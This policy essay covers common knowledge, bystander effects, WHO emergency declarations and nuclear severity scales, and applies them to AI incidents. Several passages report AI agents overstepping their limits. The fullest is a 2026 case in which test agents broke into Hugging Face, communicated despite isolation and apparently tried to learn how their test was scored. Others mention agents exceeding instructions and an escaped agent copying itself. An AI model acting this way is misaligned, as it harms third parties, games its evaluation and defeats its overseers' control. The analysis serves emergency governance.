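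Delayed messages can prevent coordination as much as lost ones. Morris and Shin describe generals whose messages always arrive, but either instantly or after a short, unknown delay. Without synchronised clocks, each general prefers to wait until he is sure the other has begun, so neither ever begins. An announcement that names an hour, such as noon Greenwich time, avoids this problem if it arrives well before then.

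The requested action should also be simple. Suppose two governments can slow a system by any amount from 0 to 100%, and care mainly about matching each other. One sees the danger directly, and the other relies on a forecast that is wrong 1% of the time. When the danger is high, the first government goes slightly below the setting its partner would choose after a correct forecast, in case the forecast is wrong. The partner then lowers its own setting to match, and the two keep adjusting in this way. Each adjustment shrinks the gap between the high-danger and low-danger settings by 2%, from 100 points to 98, then to 96, and eventually to nothing. Morris and Shin show that unless the forecast is perfect, the governments end up ignoring the danger altogether. Governments that also care about choosing the right setting will keep some of the gap. Limiting the choice to halting or continuing, or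 to a few fixed levels, avoids the problem.

### Smoke in a waiting room

People in the same room can fail to react even when no message has been lost. For *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), the American psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked male students to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room through a wall vent. They ended each trial after six minutes if nobody had reported the smoke.

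| Who was in the room | Number of trials | Trials in which a student reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student | 24 | 75% |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 | 10% |
| Three students | 8 | 38% |

If three students had each reacted as they would have alone, the chance that at least one reported the smoke would have been 1 − 0.25³, or 98%. Those who stayed in the room said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for steam, smog or a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly.

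The students could all see the smoke, and could see that the others saw it, but they did not have common knowledge that it meant danger. Each student could look calm while trying to work out what was happening, and then take the others' calm as evidence that nothing was wrong. Ministers who say nothing in public about an alarming report could mislead one another in the same way.

The experiment had only eight groups of three, all young men at one university. A review of later experiments, *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011), confirmed that people are less likely to help when others are present, but found the effect weaker in plainly dangerous situations. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020), in *Would I Be Helped?*, studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine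 in ten of them, and a victim was more likely to get help when more people were there. A street fight is much harder to mistake for something harmless than smoke from a vent. Group passivity is therefore most worrying when the signs of danger are ambiguous, as they often will be with AI.

More recent experiments vary what people know about one another's knowledge. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas and colleagues (2014) had participants choose between working alone for a certain profit and trying for a larger one, which they would get only if their partner made the same choice. Some learned the payoffs privately, some also learned from a messenger that their partner had been told, and others heard the payoffs over a loudspeaker. More people took the risk in the loudspeaker condition than in the others, as the theory predicts.

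That result leaves open whether people reason about each other's beliefs or simply respond to anything public. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) tried to separate the two in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*. In their first study, 60 people read stories in which two characters learned of an event, such as a car crash, either together or less openly. When the characters had watched it together, readers were 88% confident that one of them knew about it, and 73% confident of a belief with six layers of "she knows that he knows". For a sentence with 18 layers, which nobody could follow, 63% judged the belief justified, compared with 23% when just one character knew that the other had seen the crash.

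The second study used cartoons of two security guards and a spilt cup of coffee. When the guards had seen the spill and each other, 89.5% of 57 viewers accepted the 18-layer belief. But 17.5% also accepted it when each guard had watched from a hiding place, unaware of the other. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people generally infer common knowledge from public events, and sometimes infer it where there is none. They report that two of them made this mistake while designing the study, and that the third noticed it. An official may likewise assume that her counterparts abroad understand a warning as she does, even though they have not read it. The samples were small and the stories invented, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a ministry.

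### When one helper is enough

Common knowledge makes a joint shutdown easier, but it can make matters worse when only one person needs to act. Game theorists call this the *volunteer's dilemma*. Everyone benefits if someone helps, but helping is a burden, so each person would rather leave it to another.

If a helper loses a quarter of what each person gains when somebody helps, then with *n* people in the same position, the calculation has a stable solution in which each stays passive with probability 0.25^(1/(*n* − 1)). With two people, each stays passive 25% of the time, and nobody helps in 6% of cases. With five, those figures rise to 71% and 18%. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Behavioral Scientist* that the bystander effect is just the result of rational people following this strategy, and notes that common knowledge is a premise of the whole scenario.

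Thomas, De Freitas, DeScioli and Pinker tested this explanation in *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect*. They put participants in groups of two or five, told them about a fictional person who needed one volunteer, and varied what each participant knew about the others' knowledge. Willingness to help alternately rose and fell with each added layer of knowledge. If John thinks only he knows of the problem, he has to help. If he learns that Michael knows too, and that Michael believes John doesn't, he can expect Michael to feel responsible and leave it to him. If John then learns that Michael has worked this out and is relying on John, he has to help after all. When everyone had common knowledge of the need, people in larger groups were less likely to volunteer, as in the classic studies. According to The Psychologist, the researchers see a "major strategic component"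 in the bystander effect.

*Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (2019) reviews this and related work, and finds that people use the distinction between common and private knowledge strategically in many settings, from innuendo to moral condemnation. Most of the evidence comes from imagined situations, in which people have more time to think and less to lose than in a real emergency. The strategic explanation also only partly fits the smoke-filled room experiment, because most of the students who stayed had decided that there was no fire.

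The best way to announce an emergency depends on how many countries have to act. If ten countries must all shut down their data centres, they need a public announcement. If any one of them could telephone the supplier of a faulty program, the same announcement may leave each waiting for the others, so it should also name the country that will call. Differences between countries can help, since the one with the best connections or the least to lose is the obvious candidate. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* makes a similar point about groups with unequal members.

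### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the smoke experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He used the term "artificial general intelligence" to mean machines about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking. He argued that a fire alarm is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. Its main effect is to create common knowledge that there may be a fire, which lets people leave without looking foolish. He thought there would never be such an alarm for advanced AI. Every sign would be open to dispute, and most people would keep saying the technology was decades away until it was very close or had already arrived.

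The first premise, about how alarms work, is partly right. The students with passive companions behaved as if they needed permission to react. But people also learn about the danger from an alarm, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that information from the effect of permission, because the students who stayed put also said they had rejected the idea of a fire. Alarms also do not always give people permission to leave. *Why Building Occupants Ignore Fire Alarms* (2000), by the Canadian fire researcher Guylène Proulx, describes how people stay at their desks because they do not recognise the sound, have heard too many false alarms or do not know what to do. A bell makes it acceptable to leave largely because everyone has already learned what it means from drills and building rules.

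Yudkowsky's second premise is that experts cannot tell when a major technology is near. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and he flew two years later. Enrico Fermi doubted in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was possible, and he supervised the first one in 1942. These two cases are hand-picked, and it would be as easy to list technologies that experts expected soon but that still haven't arrived. Errors in both directions, though, support Yudkowsky's point that an expert's sense of how far off a technology is makes poor evidence. The premise is weaker now than in 2017, because testers no longer have to rely on impressions. When the UK AI Security Institute published scores for two models' hacking skills within weeks of each other, anyone could see how capable the models were at hacking, though people could still disagree about what the scores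 implied for AI in general.

The third premise is that people will not act without an alarm. Financial authorities did act on such evidence in 2026, though they took weeks and mostly gave advice. The thresholds at which some developers are supposed to tighten their safeguards could also serve as small fire alarms, because outsiders who have read them know what the signal is and what should follow. But as long as these thresholds differ and nobody can verify that one has been crossed, the signal remains as open to dispute as Yudkowsky expected.

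The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into computers during routine work, met some of the conditions for a fire alarm. They were public, so every government could assume that the others had heard of them. In September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for such incidents, which suggests that officials could by then treat the danger as real without embarrassment. But the incidents may not have caused the agreement, and they had no agreed meaning. One official could see an ordinary security failure and another the first sign of uncontrollable systems. No one had decided beforehand what governments should do after a break-in by an agent. The incidents probably served as an alarm for the specific danger of agents that exceed their instructions. They did much less to show how close far more capable systems are, which was Yudkowsky's question.

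### When the announcement is wrong

A public mistake misleads every minister rather than just one. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin analysed this problem in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). In their model, people want their actions to match both the true state of the world and what others do. Each person receives a private signal and sees a public signal shared by everyone. They give the public signal more weight than its accuracy justifies, because it also helps them predict what others will do.

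Call the precision of the public signal *α* and that of each private signal *β*, where precision is one divided by the average squared error. Let *r*, between 0 and 1, be the weight that people put on matching others. In equilibrium they give the public signal a weight of

*α*/(*α* + *β*(1 − *r*)).

If *r* is zero, this is the best possible estimate of the truth. As *r* rises, the public signal gets more weight even though it is no more accurate. Suppose many health ministries, each with its own advisers, are deciding how strict their precautions should be. In the table, *β* is 4, and *r* is 0.8 wherever the ministries want to match one another.

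| | Weight on the announcement | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No announcement | None | 0.25 |
| Poor announcement (*α* = 1), ministries care only about the truth | 20% | 0.20 |
| Poor announcement (*α* = 1), ministries also want to match one another | 56% | 0.36 |
| Announcement as precise as a ministry's own advice (*α* = 4), ministries also want to match | 83% | 0.18 |

In the third row, the poor announcement does more harm than silence, although it contains real information. If it overstates the danger by 9 points, ministries that want to match one another will on average be 5 points too strict, compared with 1.8 if they cared only about the truth. The advisers' separate mistakes largely cancel out across many countries, but everyone shares the mistake in the announcement.

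Lars Svensson, a Swedish economist, replied in 2006 that the model mostly supports openness. An announcement is worse than none only if *α* is below *β*(2*r* − 1), which can happen only when the announcement is less precise than each person's private information. In the example, *α* would have to be below 2.4, and a body that collects reports from many countries should usually be more precise than any one ministry's advisers. The model also assumes that matching others brings no benefit to society. This is false for the ten ministers, because a shutdown would fail if only nine of them carried it out.

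The danger of a mistaken announcement is greatest early in an emergency, when the announcer may know little more than most people and far less than an engineer near the incident. The announcer can limit the damage by saying how uncertain the estimate is and first asking for a precaution that is easy to reverse. A correction has to be as public as the original mistake. If the announcer tells each government privately that the alarm was false, each may keep its precautions because it expects the others to do so.

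## Declaring an emergency

A *declaration* is a public statement by a recognised authority that an emergency exists. A warning, which anyone can issue publicly or privately, only informs people of a danger. A declaration also changes what people may or should do. When the governor of a flooded province declares a state of emergency, she may call out troops and spend money that she couldn't use the day before, even if the flood is no worse.

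An emergency declaration has little force unless people know the procedure behind it, trust whoever makes it, and have settled in advance what will follow. Governments that don't know the procedure will argue about whether the declaration counts, and those that distrust whoever made it will wait to hear from their own experts. If nobody has settled what will follow, every government may accept that there is an emergency and then do nothing.

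### How the WHO declares an emergency

Under the International Health Regulations, an event is a "public health emergency of international concern" if it is extraordinary, puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease, and may require a coordinated international response. Only the WHO's director-general can declare one.

The director-general first consults the country where the event is happening. Under the amended rules in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), if the two agree that it is an emergency, the director-general asks a committee of outside experts what to recommend. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the committee must also advise on whether there is an emergency. The committee should include at least one expert the affected country has nominated. Its advice does not bind the director-general, who can declare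 an emergency against the wishes of both the country and the committee.

The director-general then issues temporary recommendations on matters such as screening travellers or tracing patients' contacts. Governments have no legal duty to follow these recommendations, which expire after three months unless the director-general renews them. A declaration also lets the WHO share with all its members information that a country gave it in confidence, and requires it to assess and publish what medical supplies countries need. Most of the new duties fall on the WHO. Member states promise to help one another only as far as their laws and resources allow.

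Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the director-general, used this procedure on 17 May 2026 for an outbreak of Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives his reasons under each criterion. The event was extraordinary partly because so much was unknown. The Congolese province of Ituri had only eight confirmed cases but 246 suspected ones, and eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak. This type of Ebola also had no approved vaccine or treatment. Other states were clearly at risk, because two travellers from the Congo had already fallen ill in Uganda's capital. Countries had to work together to find out how far the disease had spread and to expand the response. The statement originally mentioned a confirmed case in Kinshasa, but staff publicly corrected it the same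 day after a further test came back negative.

According to The Whistler's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures*, Tedros told the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of member states, that this was the first time a director-general had declared an emergency before convening the committee. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with his decision. In *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), WHO staff rated the risk as very high for the Congo, high for Uganda and both countries' neighbours, and low for everyone else. The recommendations differed by country. WHO asked neighbours to prepare laboratories and response teams, and asked all governments to report every three months on what they had done.

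The early declaration did not stop the epidemic. Uganda brought the disease under control and had no new cases between 16 July and the committee's second report in August. But the committee found that the epidemic was still growing rapidly in the Congo, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). By 17 November the Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths, and Tedros kept the emergency in force. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) names growing insecurity as the main obstacle to expanding the response, and a declaration could not make eastern Congo safe for health workers. Money was also short at the start. Tedros told the assembly in May that he had released a total of $3.9 million. Nobody knows how many people would have died if he had waited to declare the emergency.

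### The record since 2009

The WHO has declared nine emergencies of this kind. It declared none in 2025 and one in 2026.

| Event | Declared | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza ("swine flu") | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Still in force at the end of 2025 |
| Ebola in West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 |
| Zika | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 |
| Ebola in the Congo | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 |
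| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 |
| Mpox, after a new strain spread | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 |
| Ebola in the Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | Still in force on 18 November 2026 |

Several of these declarations came late. When the WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa in August 2014, more than 900 people had died, and the charity Médecins Sans Frontières had described the epidemic as out of control in June. In internal emails obtained by the Associated Press, WHO officials worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. In the Congo's previous large outbreak, the committee advised against a declaration in October 2018 and in April and June 2019. The committee's acting chairman said in June that there was nothing to gain and potentially a lot to lose, since other countries might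 close their borders. By the time the committee changed its mind in July, more than 1,600 people had died.

The legal definition does not mention the side effects of declaring an emergency. A committee that weighs them is no longer just reporting whether the criteria are met, and when it doesn't declare, outsiders can't tell whether the event is minor or the committee was worried about the side effects. But it is hard to blame experts for considering harm they can foresee. The obvious remedy is to reduce the side effects, which the WHO has tried to do by advising against border closures with each declaration.

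Directors-general have also become more willing to act alone. In July 2022 the committee split nine to six against declaring mpox an emergency, but Tedros declared one anyway. In 2026 he declared an emergency before the committee had even met. Both decisions saved time and depended more than earlier ones on one official's judgement.

### February 2020

The emergency committee first discussed the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree on whether it was an emergency. Tedros declared one a week later, on 30 January, when 18 countries outside China had a total of 98 known cases and no deaths. He had followed the procedure, and the declaration was the highest alarm then available under international law, as the WHO recalled in allAfrica's *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm*. The next day, the United States barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in China,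 although the WHO had advised against travel restrictions. In the following weeks, most governments did much less to find cases, expand testing or stock up on protective equipment.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the pandemic at the request of WHO members, reported in May 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January 2020. It called February a "lost month" in which most countries waited to see what would happen. On 11 March Tedros described COVID-19 as a pandemic. The word had no legal effect under the Regulations, but many governments announced strict measures around that time.

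By March, officials had seen Italian hospitals overflow, and Italy had locked down the whole country two days before Tedros spoke, so their response cannot be attributed to the word "pandemic" alone. The places that acted early did so for other reasons. Taiwan, which is not a WHO member, had learned from SARS and began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December. The Panel's finding suggests that declaring the emergency a week earlier would have achieved little without plans for what governments should do on the day of a declaration.

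### One alarm or several

Until 2025 the WHO could only declare an emergency or not, so Zika and COVID-19 received the same label. Its emergency committee complained about this in January 2020 and suggested adding an intermediate level of alert. With only one level, officials have to either say nothing official about a worrying outbreak or describe it in the same words as a global catastrophe.

WHO members amended the Regulations in June 2024 and added a "pandemic emergency", which is more serious than the ordinary kind. It must involve a communicable disease that has spread widely in several states, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also exceed, or be at high risk of exceeding, what health systems in those states can handle, and cause or threaten substantial social or economic disruption. Finally, the emergency must require rapid international action that involves whole governments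 and societies. Tedros decided that the 2026 Ebola outbreak did not meet these conditions.

According to Scoop's *The Amended International Health Regulations And INB*, the new definition was welcomed by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chaired the Panel. The definition answered the objection that the WHO had no authority to declare a pandemic. Its legal effects are less clear. *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci, 2025) suggests that a pandemic emergency may have substantial legal consequences under a separate pandemic agreement, such as for sharing virus samples and the benefits from them. WHO members adopted that agreement in May 2025, but early in 2026 they were still negotiating the annex on samples, without which no country could sign the agreement.

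The amendments also put the new level above the old one, but the committee had wanted one below it. Negotiators discussed an "early action alert" for events that fell short of an emergency, but dropped it. The most common problem in the record is hesitation at the start of an outbreak, and a higher level for the worst cases doesn't help with that.

### The nuclear event scale

Nuclear authorities rate events on the seven-level International Nuclear Event Scale, which the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990 so that the public could understand how serious an event was. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The rating depends on the harm to people and the environment, the damage inside the plant, and how many safeguards failed. An event that harmed nobody can reach level 3 if no safeguards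 remained. The country where the event happened chooses the rating.

After the tsunami of 11 March 2011 disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant, the Japanese regulator rated the accident at level 4. Within days, France's nuclear regulator said it was at least level 6. The Japanese regulator raised its rating to level 5 on 18 March and to level 7, the maximum, on 12 April, after estimating how much radioactive material had escaped. Chernobyl was the only earlier accident at that level. Two Japanese agencies estimated the Fukushima release at 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels, or 7% and 12% of the roughly 5.2 million released at Chernobyl. Most of the material had escaped in March, but many people who heard in April that the rating had gone from 5 to 7 thought the accident was getting worse.

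The late rating did not delay the evacuation. The government ordered people within 20 kilometres to leave on 12 March, when the official rating was still 4. The scale is for explaining events, and Japan used separate criteria to decide how to protect people. This separation has an advantage, because an official who knows that a higher rating will trigger an evacuation has a reason to choose a lower one.

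A scale lets officials declare a low level early and raise it later, and it lets them record near misses. It also invites disputes about the rating. The evidence needed to rate an emergency accurately often comes last, and a low provisional rating can reassure people who should be leaving. A scale can also measure the wrong thing. In 2009 the WHO had a six-phase scale for influenza pandemics that depended on how widely a virus had spread. It moved to the highest phase in June, which activated some governments' vaccine contracts, although most patients were only mildly ill. The WHO later abandoned the six phases.

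### When emergency powers outlast the emergency

The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen argues in *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019) that a crisis lets international organizations take powers their members never gave them, and that some of those powers become permanent. During the SARS outbreak in 2003, the WHO advised travellers to avoid Toronto, over Canada's protests, and publicly criticised China for withholding information. It had no clear legal authority to do either. The Regulations of 2005 then gave it the power to declare emergencies, issue recommendations and use unofficial reports.

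The influenza pandemic of 2009 went differently. The WHO kept the names of its emergency committee's members secret until the pandemic was over, and journalists reported that some of its influenza advisers had worked for drug companies. An official review found no wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy, and the WHO now publishes the names. Kreuder-Sonnen attributes the different outcomes to how well an organisation can defend its new powers as necessary and proportionate. The powers tend to stay if the organisation persuades its members, but critics can force it to retreat if they show that it went too far.

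His warning applies most strongly to organisations that can coerce people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council greatly expanded a list of suspected supporters of terrorism whose assets governments had to freeze, and the people on it got no hearing. The EU's highest court ruled in 2008 that the EU had violated fundamental rights when it enforced these sanctions, and the next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review complaints. The WHO, by contrast, can only make recommendations. Its power to use unofficial reports also arguably deserved to outlast SARS, since it makes outbreaks harder to hide, and member states approved it in an ordinary negotiation.

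The usual safeguards are time limits, independent review and published reasons, and the WHO's rules on emergencies contain some of each. The time limits are weak because the WHO can keep renewing its own recommendations. These expire after three months and should not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the declaration, yet the WHO was still renewing its recommendations on polio in 2025, eleven years after declaring that emergency. A stronger rule would require someone else, such as the member states, to approve a renewal after the first year.

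### Severity scales for AI

AI officials will need a way to sort incidents, because there are far too many to treat each as an emergency. The number of incidents in the OECD's database rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Part of the rise may reflect more news coverage.

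In 2024, the OECD proposed terms for AI events of increasing severity. An AI *hazard* could plausibly lead to harm, an *incident* has led to harm, and a *serious incident* involves harm such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. An *AI disaster*, the most severe category, disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope. The US government has had a six-level scale for all cyber incidents since 2016, and federal agencies are supposed to form a joint coordination group when an incident reaches level 3.

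The scales differ in how they would treat an AI agent that escapes from a test environment and does no damage.

| Scale | What it rates | Would it register a harmless escape? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD terms | Actual or plausible harm | Yes, as a hazard |
| US cyber incident scale | Likely harm to safety, security, the economy and public confidence | Only at a low level |
| Developers' capability thresholds | What a model can do | No, unless the escape revealed a new capability |
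| Nuclear event scale, if adapted to AI | Harm, internal damage and failed safeguards | Yes, up to the middle of the scale |

The nuclear approach seems the most useful for agents, because the number of safeguards left is a better guide to the next incident than the damage so far. But nuclear engineers can list a reactor's safeguards and test each one, while AI developers agree much less about what their safeguards are, or whether one that worked on earlier models will stop a more capable one.

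A severity level alone doesn't determine when a government should act. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), the research institute RAND Europe asked governments and developers to agree on what counts as a loss of control and how to detect it. Chatham House wants governments to prepare emergency powers that take effect automatically under predefined conditions. Officials could demand data from companies at short notice, restrict a system temporarily and call on international partners. Courts would limit these powers, and governments would have to use them openly. Companies would agree on "red lines" that require them to shut down models or send out fixes at the same time. These proposals describe the emergency response in more detail than the conditions that would trigger it, which are harder to define.

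### Would the Hugging Face attack have qualified?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers around the world share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, and that the 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files although they should have been isolated. No international body had the power to declare an AI emergency, but the WHO's three criteria can be applied to the case.

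The event was extraordinary in how it happened, because hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered. But criminals break into technology companies every day, so a body that looked only at the result might have seen one more security breach. The 2026 Ebola declaration supports considering more than the result, since the WHO counted uncertainty about the size of the outbreak as a reason to call it extraordinary. Between 16 and 20 July, outsiders were also uncertain about who was behind the attack and whether it would continue.

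The risk to other states is less certain. Developers in many countries download files from Hugging Face and use them in their own products, so one altered file could have spread widely, and everyone who used the site had reason to check their downloads. But METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. The attacker and the victim were both companies with offices in the United States, and a possible route to other countries is weaker evidence of risk to other states than two patients in a Kampala hospital.

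The need for a coordinated response was hardest to justify. OpenAI could stop its own agents, and Hugging Face could repair its own systems, without help from any government. Coordination would have been useful for getting other developers to check whether their agents were doing the same, which was worth doing because agents were behind other break-ins that year. The WHO's criterion requires only that an event *may* need a coordinated response, so a cautious official could have considered it met.

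On balance, the case for declaring a full emergency was weak, though it was strongest before anyone had identified the agents. Once OpenAI knew the agents were its own and could stop them, the danger looked more like a systemic vulnerability than a continuing emergency. On a graded scale, the attack would probably have deserved a middle rating, because safeguards had failed, and a public request that other developers search their logs. If the only alert available had been a full declaration, officials would have had to either exaggerate the event or say nothing.

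### Who could declare, and what should follow

An AI developer has the best evidence of an emergency but shouldn't make the final decision on whether to declare one, because its share price and reputation depend on the outcome. Chatham House suggests making national AI safety institutes trusted public authorities, since they already test models together and have agreements with developers. They would need secure funding, political legitimacy and a formal role in emergencies. But China does not belong to the institutes' international network, so Chinese officials might see a declaration about a Chinese model as a political attack. The World Internet Conference, which is based in Beijing, prefers a system centred on the United Nations. More governments would recognise a UN declaration, but the UN has less technical expertise and no established access to developers' logs.

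Whoever declares an emergency will have to act on incomplete evidence, as Tedros did with eight confirmed cases in Ituri. The minimum evidence might be logs or other technical evidence that someone independent of the developer has examined, and a credible account of how the danger could reach other countries. As with the WHO, the country concerned should be able to comment on the decision but not block it, though a 48-hour limit may be too long for software. The declaration should state which evidence is uncertain and when the next review is.

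Declaring an emergency should automatically trigger only steps that cause little disruption. A declaration could require developers to preserve their logs, look for the same pattern in their own systems and report the result within a day. The declaring body could also be allowed to share confidential reports with governments at risk, as the WHO does. Shutting down a widely used model should require a separate decision because, as with warnings, more disruptive steps need stronger evidence. If every declaration led to a shutdown, a sensible official would have to wait much longer before declaring an emergency. The WHO committee faced the same difficulty in 2019, when it expected a declaration to lead to border closures.

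Sociologists who study disasters have found that people in physical danger rarely panic and usually help one another. An emergency declaration is more likely to cause a financial panic, because investors and customers who expect others to leave have good reason to leave first. Whoever declares the emergency can reduce the risk of panic by saying what the declaration does not mean. For example, the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine's *Why the WHO has declared an Ebola emergency* explains that the declaration was meant to improve coordination and did not signal an immediate risk to the global public.

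Political pressure can lead to unjustified declarations or block justified ones. A government could use an emergency to keep out a rival's products, or press for silence about its own companies. Habibi and colleagues fear that even the amended health rules may become more political as they deal with money and access to medicines. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025. Fixed criteria and published reasons won't remove such pressure, but they help outsiders notice when similar incidents are treated differently.

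Unlike a virus, a hacker or an AI agent with internet access can read an emergency declaration. Like an incident report, a declaration can help attackers if it describes an unrepaired flaw, and announcing a shutdown in advance gives an escaped agent time to copy itself elsewhere. If only a few companies have to act, officials should tell them privately first and make the declaration once the fix is ready. When hundreds of organisations have to act together, secrecy is hardly possible, but the declaration can still leave out how the attack works. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, delaying the declaration mainly keeps the victims uninformed.

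## Coordinating the response

*Response coordination* means deciding who does what, and with whose authority and resources, once people recognise an emergency. The table shows how much harder these decisions are when companies own the system and several countries are affected.

| Question | A flood in one province | An AI system doing damage in several countries |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening? | Officials can see and measure the water | The developer and the cloud companies have the logs, and each sees only its own part |
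| Who leads? | The governor | Each government leads at home, and nobody leads overall |
| Who has legal authority? | The province can close roads and order people to leave | A government can give orders to companies on its territory, but the system may be running elsewhere |
| Who supplies people and equipment? | Fire brigades and the army | Mostly the developer, because few officials know the system well |
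| When does it end? | When the water has gone down | When somebody can show that the system has stopped everywhere |
| What do people learn? | An inquiry can question everyone involved | Companies may withhold evidence as trade secrets, and governments as state secrets |

In an AI emergency, officials usually have to ask the engineers who understand the system what is going on, and those engineers usually have no public authority to act themselves. Their employer may also be responsible for the damage. Competitors have people with similar skills, but the company will hesitate to let them look inside its model.

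### Asking for help after a nuclear accident

Governments settled some of these questions for nuclear accidents in the IAEA's assistance convention, which came into force on 26 February 1987. A state that needs help can ask another member state or the IAEA, even if the accident happened abroad, but must say what kind of help it needs. A state that receives a request must decide promptly whether it can help and on what terms, but is free to refuse. Members are supposed to tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could lend.

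The state that asked for help directs the work on its own territory, while the foreign team keeps its own supervisor. Help can be free, or the receiving state can reimburse the costs. States deciding whether to charge must consider the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear plants. Either side can ask to end the arrangement.

The rule on liability is the most useful one for AI. Unless the states agree otherwise, the receiving state may not sue its helpers for damage they cause while helping, and must deal with claims from third parties. It must also compensate the helpers for their own injuries and lost equipment. The rule does not protect individuals who cause harm deliberately. States can opt out of it, as Algeria did, according to the IAEA's list of reservations. The treaty (United Nations, 1987) also allows members to make more detailed arrangements with each other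 beforehand.

In December 2001, three men collecting wood near the Georgian village of Lia found two hot metal containers in the snow and used them to keep warm overnight. The containers were strong radiation sources left over from Soviet generators. Georgia asked the IAEA for help in January, and crews recovered the containers in February with advice from foreign experts. Hospitals in France and Russia treated the two most seriously injured men.

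The convention worked well here because the Georgian government wanted help and the danger stayed in one place. It would be less useful if a government hid an accident, because nobody can send help under the convention without a request. An AI version would also have to include companies, because a ministry whose hospitals had lost their AI system could not borrow the right engineers from a government that employed none. Developers would have to list people they could lend, and agree in advance on secrecy and liability. There has been little work on this. *International AI Institutions* names post-disaster relief bodies, such as the World Food Programme, among the models that people rarely propose for AI.

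### Computer emergency teams and WannaCry

A *computer emergency response team* helps organisations deal with attacks and warns others about them. The first opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a self-copying program disrupted much of the early internet. Most countries now have a national team, and many companies have their own. The teams keep lists of contacts, share technical descriptions of attacks and pass on warnings to victims, but they usually cannot order anyone to act.

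On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began encrypting files around the world and demanding payment to unlock them. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited in March, but many organisations had not installed it. Private companies led the early response in Britain, working with the National Cyber Security Centre, which was only a few months old. In the EU, national teams used their shared procedures for the first time.

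That evening a security researcher noticed that the program contacted an unregistered web address, and he registered it to study the infections. This turned out to stop most of the spread, because the program shut down if the address answered. He could also see which computers contacted the address, and this helped others warn the victims.

Britain's health service had more trouble. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital and health trusts. The health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had not tested it locally, so it was not immediately clear who was in charge. Hospitals reported the attack to different organisations, including the police. Some shut down their systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough.

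The network of teams was good at finding out what was happening, because its members already knew and trusted one another, but it was much worse at getting people to act on that information. Six weeks after WannaCry, another attack, NotPetya, spread partly through the same flaw on computers that still lacked the fix. The defenders were also lucky that WannaCry stopped when somebody registered a web address, because few attacks can be stopped that way.

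The teams would be an obvious first contact if an AI agent broke into computers abroad. They answer calls at night, and the victim's first steps are the same as after any other break-in. But a team skilled at tracing attacks may know little about why a model behaves as it does, so it would need a named contact at each frontier developer.

### What has to exist beforehand

Chatham House compares WannaCry with the 2007–08 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic to support its claim about the value of existing institutions. In the financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries already had staff and legal powers. All the major economies suffered at once, and experts understood how the trouble was spreading. In the pandemic, governments argued about the origin of the virus, competed for vaccines and mostly improvised their own responses.

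The comparison is suggestive, but three crises are too few to show which condition mattered most. The WHO had existed for more than seventy years when COVID-19 appeared, so having an institution is not enough. Wilkinson and colleagues accept this when they point to the WHO's lack of enforcement powers. Their claim is also mainly about the rules governments make after a crisis, and those rules may be good even if the emergency response was poor.

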